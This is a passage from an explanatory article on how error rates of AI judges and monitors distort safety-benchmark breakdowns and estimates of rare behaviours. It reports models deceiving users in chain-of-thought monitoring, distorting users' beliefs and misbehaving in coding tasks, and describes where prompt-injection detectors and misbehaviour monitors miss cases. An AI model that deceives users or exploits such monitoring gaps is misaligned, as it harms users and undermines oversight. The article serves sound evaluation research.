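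Many breakdowns have no such check. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi and colleagues report attack success rates for five types of harm and ten countries, but they give only a pooled figure, 82.9%, for the judge's agreement with people. France, Indonesia and Türkiye had no human labels. Averaged over ten leading models, the success rate was 40.7% for self-harm and 47.6% for hate, and they suggest that models find discriminatory content harder to refuse. With thousands of responses in each category, chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but it could arise if the judge is somewhat stricter about hate than about self-harm.

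### Three claims that need different things

People use a breakdown to support at least three kinds of claim, and each one needs different error rates to be equal.

| Claim | Sensitivity and specificity must be equal across |
|---|---|
| Violence is this model's worst category | Categories, for that model |
| This model is the safest one on violence | Models, within that category |
| This model's violence rate has fallen since the last version | The two versions, within that category |

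The first claim is usually the hardest to support because it compares responses about different subjects. The second can hold even when the first fails. If the judge in the opening example has a specificity of 0.90 on every model's answers about violence, it overstates every model's violence rate but still ranks the models correctly on average. A table of results by model and category can therefore be reliable for comparing models within a category but misleading for comparing categories.

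Claims about change are also more reliable than claims about the worst category, as long as the judge's errors stay the same over time. False positives then affect both measurements and mostly cancel. If the true rates of fraud and violence both fall by 5 points, the flagged rates fall by 4.4 and 4.0 points because J is higher for fraud. A claim that one category improved more than another therefore requires similar J in both, but not matching false-positive rates.

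However, both measurements must use the same version of the judge. Hu and colleagues graded the same responses with several versions of the GPT-5 judge that differed only in the examples in their instructions. The false-positive rate ranged from 6.5% to 12.2% on violence but only from 1.8% to 2.6% on sexual content. A developer who made such a change to the judge could report a rise in violence even if no response had changed. Regrading the old model's saved responses with the new judge avoids this.

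### The MLCommons hazard table

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark reports results for each of eleven hazards. Eight models each received 24 requests per hazard, so each rate for plain requests is a share of 192 responses. Readers can use this total to calculate how many responses the judges flagged.

| Hazard | Plain requests: flags out of 192 | Plain requests: flagged rate | Under attack: flagged rate | Change in points |
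|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 3 | 1.6% | 16.7% | +15.1 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 7 | 3.6% | 17.9% | +14.2 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 10 | 5.2% | 14.8% | +9.6 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 14 | 7.3% | 16.9% | +9.6 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 17 | 8.9% | 20.5% | +11.6 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.5% | 19.7% | +8.3 |
| Intellectual Property | 27 | 14.1% | 22.7% | +8.6 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 27 | 14.1% | 16.1% | +2.0 |
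| Hate | 34 | 17.7% | 21.8% | +4.1 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.7% | 20.6% | +2.9 |
| Sexual Content | 39 | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |

The lowest rate is based on three flags. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.5%, and the interval for weapons runs from 1.8% to 7.3%, so the table doesn't show which rate is lower. The real intervals are wider, because models often fail on the same requests. If all eleven hazards had the same flagged rate of 11%, chance would put the highest and lowest about 7 points apart. The actual gap is almost 19 points, so most of the spread on plain requests isn't sampling error.

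The way the team chose the requests could have created some of it. Maple and colleagues first ran about 12,000 candidate requests on 12 models and kept those where the benchmark's judges flagged at least two responses. At that stage, at least 17% of the responses to each chosen request were flagged. In the benchmark itself, the rate for Violent Crimes was 1.6%. The benchmark used different models, which may be safer, but some of the original flags were probably false alarms or one-off failures. Requests chosen because of a false alarm would be most likely in hazards where models almost never misbehave. Maple and colleagues caution that the requests aren't a random sample of each hazard.

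### Why did the hazards move closer together?

Under attack, the gap between the hazards with the highest and lowest rates of unsafe responses shrinks from 18.8 points to 7.9. Maple and colleagues attribute this to real model behaviour. They say models refuse plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, so attacks that disguise the request have the most refusals to overcome in those categories, while hazards that already had high rates have less room to rise.

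A weak judge could also make the hazards' flagged rates more similar. If its error rates are the same for every hazard, it multiplies all the gaps by J. The distance under attack is 0.42 times the distance on plain requests. The published error rates imply a similar J, 0.457, but the benchmark's flagged rates are too low for those error rates to be right. A false-positive rate shared by all the hazards can't be much higher than the lowest flagged rate under attack, 14.8%.

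With that limit and the published sensitivity of 0.836, J would be at least 0.69. Even if the judges made no mistakes on plain requests, a J of 0.69 would shrink 18.8 points only to about 12.9. Uniform judge error could therefore explain at most about half of the narrowing. It could explain all of it only if the judges missed at least 43% of harmful responses under attack, and the published figure is 16.4%.

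Uniform error also wouldn't change the order of the hazards, apart from chance. But Sexual Content went from the highest rate to the fifth lowest, and Suicide & Self-Harm went from joint fourth highest to second lowest. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5. Either the attacks really worked better on some hazards than on others, or the judges' errors changed by different amounts across hazards.

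Error rates probably differ between hazards because the grading rules differ. For nine of the hazards, a response counts as unsafe if it gets the top score either for making the harmful behaviour seem acceptable or for helping someone carry it out. For Privacy and Sexual Content, only the second score counts. Suppose each score is wrongly set to the top level on 5% of safe responses, independently. The false-positive rate would then be almost 10% for the nine hazards and 5% for the other two. The judges also apply stricter rules to child sexual exploitation, where a fictional setting is no excuse.

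If error rates can differ by hazard, almost any explanation fits the table. For example, the judges could have wrongly flagged 15% of harmless role-play about violent crime, which would produce the whole rise in that row. The existing human labels can't rule this out because they cover 859 responses to only 15 requests, fewer than two per hazard on average.

Reading 50 randomly chosen flagged responses from the attacked runs would easily show whether the attacks really raised the Violent Crimes rate, provided the sample covered most of the 24 requests. Nearly all the flags would be correct if the rise is real, but at most about one in ten would be if the true rate didn't rise above 1.6%.

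For Sexual Content, the unflagged responses matter more. If the true rate under attack were 30% and every flag were correct, about 15% of unflagged responses would contain a missed harm, so a random sample of 100 should contain about 15. To explain the narrowing as a whole, people would need to label random samples of flagged and unflagged responses from every hazard, with and without attacks. They would also need new requests to learn whether the pattern holds beyond these 24.

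### Calibration labels for each category

The direct remedy is to measure the judge separately in each category. In the fraud and violence example, suppose the judge has graded a very large number of responses and the evaluator wants each category's true rate to within 3 points. These are the approximate numbers of randomly chosen human labels needed:

| Method | Fraud | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 110 | 235 |
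| Human labels alone | 385 | 385 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 150 | 600 |

Violence needs more labels because the judge grades it less accurately, so dividing the labels equally between categories would waste some of them. Eleven categories as hard as violence would take about 2,600 labels for one model with the best method. Rogan–Gladen needs more labels, but they can be reused for several models if the judge has the same error rates on all of them within each category, which may make the extra labels worthwhile.

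Checking whether the judge is equally accurate in every category doesn't save much work, just as it didn't for models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 0.98 and 0.90, you need about 140 harmless responses from each category.

Samples chosen to cover many categories often have very few labels in each. *XL-SafetyBench* had 100 human labels per country, spread over five types of harm. If they were spread evenly, each type of harm had 20 labels per country, and one wrong verdict would change the measured agreement by 5 percentage points.

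### Partial pooling

With few labels, a separate error rate for each category is noisy, and a single pooled rate is biased. Partial pooling is a compromise between them. It uses a multilevel model, which treats the categories' error rates as scattered around a common average and estimates both the average and the amount of scatter. Each category's estimate is then roughly

average + w × (category's own measured rate − average)

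w = variance between categories / (variance between categories + sampling variance)

The sampling variance measures the random error in the category's own rate. With many labels it is small, so w is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the category's own rate. With few labels, w is close to 0 and the estimate stays near the average.

Suppose fraud and violence are two of many categories, whose false-positive rates average 6% with a standard deviation of 4 points. (The four false-positive rates in the GPT-5 table above have a standard deviation of 3.4 points.) People label 50 harmless responses in each category and find one false alarm for fraud (2%) and five for violence (10%). With w at about 0.59, the estimated false-positive rates become 3.7% and 8.3%. Using these in the Rogan–Gladen correction gives estimated true rates of 8.3% for fraud and 11.8% for violence. The false gap is now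 3.5 points, compared with 7.2 before any correction and 8.6 with the fully pooled correction.

Using each category's own false-positive rate would remove the gap on average, but an estimate from 50 labels is unstable. If we count only the error from that rate, the corrected figure for violence would typically be off by 4.8 points with separate rates and 3.2 points with partial pooling. The two methods do about equally well for fraud.

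Partial pooling pulls every category's estimate towards the average, so it would still undercorrect a category where the judge is unusually prone to false alarms. It also needs enough categories to estimate how much they vary, and four are hardly enough. An evaluator who knows why some categories are harder can build that into the model, for example by pulling the estimates for violent hazards towards one average and those for privacy and copyright hazards towards another.

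### Merging or withholding categories

When there are too few labels even for partial pooling, an evaluator can merge categories. Fraud and tax evasion might become "financial crime", with one corrected rate for the pair. The calibration sample has to contain the two in the same proportions as the test, or the pooled error rate will be wrong. The evaluator should also decide to merge them before seeing the results, since merging afterwards makes it easy to hide one category's bad results by combining them with another's good ones.

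Evaluators can also publish a range for each category. If they know only that specificity is between 0.90 and 0.98 in every category, the true rate in the opening example is between 1% and 10% for fraud and between 10% and 18.2% for violence. The ranges meet at 10%, so the two categories might have the same true rate.

Maple and colleagues withheld the results for each model on each hazard because they were too uncertain to publish. Each figure would rest on 24 plain requests, so a single flag would move it by 4 points. If a model's responses had the same 11% probability of being flagged on every hazard, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 points between its best and worst hazards. The team requires margins of error for results this sensitive, but any margin it could calculate now would cover only sampling error, not the judges' mistakes.

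## Can a graded evaluation measure a rare behaviour?

A judge can measure a rare behaviour only if its false-positive rate is well below the rate of the behaviour itself. Otherwise most of its flags are false alarms, and the reported figure mainly measures how often the judge makes mistakes. The example judge's false-positive rate of 5% acts as a floor:

| True rate | Flagged rate | Precision | False alarms per real case flagged |
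|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 5.09% | 1.8% | 56 |
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.2% | 556 |
| 0% | 5% | 0% | All flags are false |

The Rogan–Gladen correction subtracts the judge's false-positive rate, but the evaluator has to estimate that rate, and any error carries over into the result. With 1,000 test responses, 100 human-labelled positives and 100 human-labelled negatives for calibration, and a true rate of 1%, the corrected estimate has a margin of about ±5 percentage points. Almost 90% of the estimate's variance comes from having only 100 labelled negatives. Narrowing the margin to ±0.5 points would take about 10,000 of them, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of test responses.

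At a true rate of 0.1%, a useful margin of error would be about ±0.05 percentage points, and reaching it would take roughly a million labelled negatives. People could get the same margin without the judge by labelling 15,000 random responses themselves.

### Proving that the floor is low

Some judges have false-positive rates much lower than 5%, but an evaluator needs evidence of that. The evaluator can use the rule of three to work out how much. If a judge makes no mistakes on n harmless responses, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. A judge with false-positive rate f grades all n responses correctly with probability (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n.

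If a judge grades 100 negatives without a mistake, this shows only that its false-positive rate is below 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives, or about 4,700 if the judge makes one mistake. A judge whose rate is below 0.1% can still easily fail this test. If its real rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of grading 3,000 negatives without a mistake.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% is too high for many purposes. If the behaviour also occurs in 0.1% of responses and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90, slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. For nine in ten flags to be right, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.01%. To show a rate that low, the judge would have to grade 30,000 negative responses without a false positive.

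Measuring rare behaviour takes many runs, even with a perfect grader. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs. They build on subset simulation, which breaks the rare event into a chain of more common steps and needs only about 100,000 runs. Using fewer runs does not make the grading more accurate, though, and in their jailbreak experiments a judge's verdict can still define what counts as a jailbreak.

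### Detectors of hijacked agents

The negatives in a calibration set also have to resemble the ones in real use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent through prompt injection. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in these evaluations, but real attacks are probably much rarer.

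One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.88, which sounds respectable. It caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of other sessions. Its precision depends on how common attacks are:

| Share of sessions that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 2% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

At a 2% attack rate, a security team would get about 12 false alerts for every real one. This ratio also depends on the type of harmless session, because the detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of a harder set. At the same attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard.

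Using a strong AI model as the judge didn't solve the problem. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions that asks a model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it caught 87% of attacks but also flagged 31% of sessions without an attack. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, 5.4% of the sessions it flagged would be real attacks.

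A simpler detector, which looked only at the words in each session, scored almost perfectly on synthetic sessions, but it had learned the templates used to write them. It flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions in the test, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate on such sessions was below about 0.4%. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it on recorded sessions from another benchmark, it flagged none of them, although attackers had succeeded in 2,294. The 825 correct results were good evidence about the detector's performance on other sessions made from the same templates, but almost no evidence about its performance elsewhere.

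### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A well-known dispute over a rare condition and an imperfect test began in April 2020. Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting the sample to match the county's population, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. This meant there were 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases. It also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, far below the 0.5% to 1% that other researchers had estimated elsewhere.

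The estimate depended on the test's specificity. The test had given two false positives in 401 samples known to have no antibodies, a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the survey's 50 positive results would be false. But two errors in 401 samples are also compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 1.8%, which would produce about 60 false positives among 3,330 uninfected people, more than the 50 positives the survey found.

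Small changes in the assumed false-positive rate therefore change the answer completely. With a sensitivity of 0.80, and before any adjustment for population, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives these infection rates:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected infection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1.5% | 0% |

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the data with a model that estimated the infection rate, the sensitivity and the specificity together. Their 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 1.8%. They concluded that the data gave no strong evidence of a substantial infection rate.

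Bendavid and colleagues then revised their paper, pooling 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity as if the test had the same error rates everywhere. Gelman and Carpenter objected that the studies disagreed too much for that. When they let the error rates vary between studies, with only weak assumptions about how much, the interval widened to 0% to 16%. Three studies of sensitivity were too few to rule out a test that missed most infections. Under the stronger assumption that the error rates varied only modestly, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

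The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), uses 14 assessments of specificity and estimates it at 99.5%, with an interval of 99.2% to 99.7%. It estimates that 1.2% of the people tested had been infected, or 2.8% after adjusting the sample to match the county. The interval for the adjusted figure is 1.3% to 4.2%, so its lower end is about half the original 2.5%.

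Another reanalysis, *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), also found that the survey data alone couldn't exclude an infection rate of zero. Its preferred range was 0.4% to 1.8%, partly because common sense ruled out zero. The county already had about 1,200 confirmed cases, so some residents had been infected.

Testing ten times as many residents would have done little to settle the dispute, because the main uncertainty came from the 401 samples. An AI developer has the same problem if it runs a judge over millions of conversations but checks the judge on a few hundred harmless ones.

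### When the judge reports zero

A judge that flags nothing has no false alarms to subtract. The Rogan–Gladen formula becomes

true rate = (0 + specificity − 1) / J

which is zero or negative for any judge better than chance, however common the behaviour really is.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate was supposed to catch bad conversations before customers saw a pattern of failures. It flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The assistant's typical faults included adding items to the cart that nobody had ordered and failing to place an order after the customer confirmed it.

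The gate failed because the developers had not connected it to the scores that an AI judge gave each conversation. It flagged a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate flagged none. The gate's sensitivity to the defects that the reviewers cared about was close to zero, and so was its J. With J that low, no formula can recover the true rate from the gate's results.

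Zhang and colleagues conclude that a report of zero can't limit the true rate without independent human data. That is right for a gate whose sensitivity nobody has measured. But if human labels show that sensitivity is at least a, then zero flags among n responses mean that the true rate is below about

3 / (n × a)

If a judge catches at least half of real cases and flags none of 3,000 responses, the true rate is below 0.2%. The ordering gate missed all 23 defects, which shows only that its sensitivity was probably below about 13%. That sensitivity could be zero, so the formula gives no useful upper limit on the true rate.

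The human count in that batch was probably too low as well, since it relied on one analyst. When two people separately labelled a sample of 80 conversations, one found 15 with defects and the other found 9, and they agreed on 8. In most of the cases where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

An evaluator can guard against a meaningless score of zero by running known failures through the whole pipeline, including the step that turns the judge's verdicts into the final number. In this case, a few conversations with obvious defects would have exposed the fault.

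### The deception monitor in GPT-5's system card

AI developers now publish rates of unwanted behaviour in real conversations, some of them very low. For its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. On a representative set of conversations, the monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations.

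These figures seem to be enough for a correction, because

true rate = flagged rate × precision / sensitivity

The result is 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. Wang and colleagues use the same formula in SCARCE, but they measure precision and sensitivity on labelled data from the population they are studying. The system card doesn't give the share of deceptive conversations in OpenAI's internal dataset. If that share differs from the share in real use, the precision will differ too.

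*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) shows how much less precise a detector can be when the events it looks for are rare. The paper tested a detector that finds economic announcements from sudden moves in stock prices, comparing its results with the official calendar on three sets of dates. None of its detections were false on the set where every candidate was a real announcement, but 82% were false on the set where only about 10% of candidates were real. Someone who had checked the detector only on the other two sets, where most candidates were real, would have expected a precision of about 96% on this one instead of 18%.

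The monitor's false-positive rate depends on the missing share. If p is the share of deceptive conversations in the internal dataset, then

false-positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

With OpenAI's figures, this is 0.197 × p / (1 − p). Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the result gives:

| Deceptive share of the internal dataset | Implied false-positive rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking |
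|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 19.7% | Impossible (−23%) | Impossible (−27%) |

The last row fails for the same reason as the MLCommons correction. The monitor flagged far fewer real responses than a false-positive rate of 19.7% alone would produce. So either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or the monitor's false-positive rate was lower in real use than on the dataset. The second seems more likely, because developers usually fill such datasets with many positive examples and often include difficult negative ones.

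The monitor flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, so its false-positive rate on that model can't be much above 2.1%. If its sensitivity was 84% in real use and its error rates were the same for both models, the true rate of deception was between 3.3% and 5.7% for o3 and between 0% and 2.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Under the same assumptions, gpt-5-thinking's true rate was 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points lower than o3's whatever the false-positive rate was, so the improvement is much more certain than either rate. The published data therefore support the claim that deception fell, but they don't establish whether gpt-5-thinking deceived users in 2% of responses or almost never.

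### Rates below one in a thousand

Other published rates are much lower, and a tiny false-positive rate could account for them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often conversations show signs of distress:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
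| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve. In a footnote, it explains that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But the post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the figures.

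Evaluators can calculate how accurate a detector must be to measure a rare behaviour. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and the detector catches 90% of them, at least half of its flags will be wrong unless its false-positive rate is below about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 messages. Demonstrating that rate would take about 33,000 messages without such signs, none of which the detector flags.

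The share of users could be even more sensitive to error, since each user sends many messages. If a single flagged message were enough to count a user, a false-positive rate of 0.001% per message would wrongly count about 0.1% of people who sent 100 messages a week, more than the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets from messages to users, so this may not apply.

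In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to see how often the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations.

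Sharma and colleagues checked both models against labelled data. The first kept almost 90% of conversations that had any moderate or severe problem. If it kept the same share of the severe distortions of reality, correcting for the ones it discarded would raise their rate only from 0.076% to about 0.084%. False alarms could change the rate much more. For the second model, they report that over 95% of ratings were within one severity level of the human rating. But a model that rated every moderate conversation as severe would also pass that test, and it could greatly overstate the severe rate.

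The study also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as users acting on false beliefs or regretting a message Claude had written for them. It found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052% that covers only sampling error. One false alarm per 10,000 conversations would account for about 150 of the roughly 720 cases. The true rate would then be below the interval if there were no missed cases.

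Using several models in sequence makes such a low false-positive rate plausible, because a harmless conversation is counted only if every model misclassifies it. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that their figures for actual harm are probably lower limits, because many users never return to say that they regret something. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the figures are lower limits only if missed cases outnumber false alarms.

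An analysis of 1.5 million conversations detected no cases of users adopting value judgments that weren't their own. By the rule of three, the rate of detected cases is below about 1 in 500,000. If the method catches only one real case in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 50,000. The method's sensitivity could be even lower, because people rarely announce that they have taken on someone else's values.

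### Later system cards

OpenAI has since begun estimating rates by giving a new model the beginnings of real conversations and grading how it continues them. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy, so 0.0466% would. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives about 0.056%. One more false positive per 11,000 responses would produce the whole difference. The two estimates also used conversations from different periods, so they aren't good evidence that harassment increased.

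OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. It found them by comparing GPT-5.4's real responses with new responses that the same model gave to the same conversations. The two sets should have had similar rates but sometimes didn't. This comparison can reveal a bias without human labels, but it can't reveal mistakes that affect both sets equally. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations makes its monitor wrongly flag some answers as containing invented facts, possibly more often for one model than for the other.

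The GPT-5.5 card also reports how often the model misbehaved when it continued real coding tasks from inside OpenAI. A monitor rated each continuation from 0 to 4, with 4 the most severe. It gave a 3 to 0.01% of them and never gave a 4.

To check whether the monitor could recognise serious cases, OpenAI had it rate 21 transcripts that people had labelled as level 3, ten times each. It gave a rating of 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. The repeats show that the monitor is consistent, but the sample is still only 21 transcripts. Even if the monitor had caught every one, it could still miss up to about 13% of similar cases.

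OpenAI then tested how well the monitor would recognise new kinds of misbehaviour. It removed the description of one kind at a time from the instructions and had the monitor rate known examples of that kind. The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases at least a 2, but fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, so these lower ratings matter. The finding that nothing reached level 4 is therefore decent evidence against familiar kinds of severe misbehaviour and much weaker evidence against unfamiliar ones.

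### Checking flagged and unflagged responses

When a behaviour is rare, the most useful way to spend human labels is usually a two-stage design, in which people check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged responses and weight the results, as in the audit described earlier. The estimate is

number of cases = flagged responses × share of the flagged sample that is real + unflagged responses × share of the unflagged sample that is real

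Suppose there are a million conversations and 1,000 of them are real cases. The example judge divides them like this:

| | Real cases | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |

If people check 2,000 of the flagged conversations, they will find about 35 real cases. Scaling up gives about 900 real cases among all the flagged conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly 600 to 1,200. This estimate is reasonably good even though more than 98% of the flags are wrong, and it doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

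Real cases are harder to count among the unflagged conversations. If people check 1,000 unflagged conversations, there is a 90% chance that they will find no real cases. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with up to about 2,850 misses, far more than the actual 100. If they find one real case, it counts as about 949 in the estimate, and the estimated total roughly doubles.

If people instead used all 3,000 labels on randomly chosen conversations, without a judge, they would find about three real cases, and the 95% interval for the total would run from about 200 to 2,900. The judge therefore helps show that there are at least 600 cases, but it doesn't help show that there are fewer than 3,000.

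Sampling more heavily from suspicious unflagged conversations finds more of the missed cases. In OpenAI's monitoring, people would check some of the cases rated 2, where most unfamiliar misbehaviour would probably be. But this barely lowers the upper limit, because the hundreds of thousands of conversations that don't look suspicious could still contain a few thousand real cases.

Planted cases can give a much lower limit on the number of missed cases. Suppose the evaluator adds 100 known examples to the conversations and the judge flags 90 of them. The judge's sensitivity is probably at least 0.83, so if it flagged 900 real cases, it missed no more than about 190. This limit assumes that the real cases are as easy to recognise as the planted ones. If the judge caught only half of the real cases, as could happen with an unfamiliar behaviour, it missed 900.

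Privacy can also limit human checking. Sharma and colleagues studied their 1.5 million conversations through summaries written by AI models, so that people didn't have to read users' messages. Estimating precision in real use requires at least some conversations that users have agreed to let people read.

### What confirmed cases prove

A confirmed case is useful even when nobody knows the judge's error rates. If people read 2,000 flagged conversations and confirm 35 cases, the behaviour occurred at least 35 times in the million conversations, whatever the unread ones contain. If the 2,000 were a random sample of the flags, the interval above also supports a lower limit of about 600 cases. Once a developer has confirmed one case, it can't claim that its model never shows the behaviour, however low the reported rate.

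The reviewers' confirmations have to be correct, which is difficult when nearly all the flags are false. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless conversations, they will add about 20 false cases to the 35 real ones, and the estimate for the flagged conversations will rise from about 900 to about 1,400. A second reviewer can reread those 55 conversations in a small fraction of the time it took to read the original 2,000.
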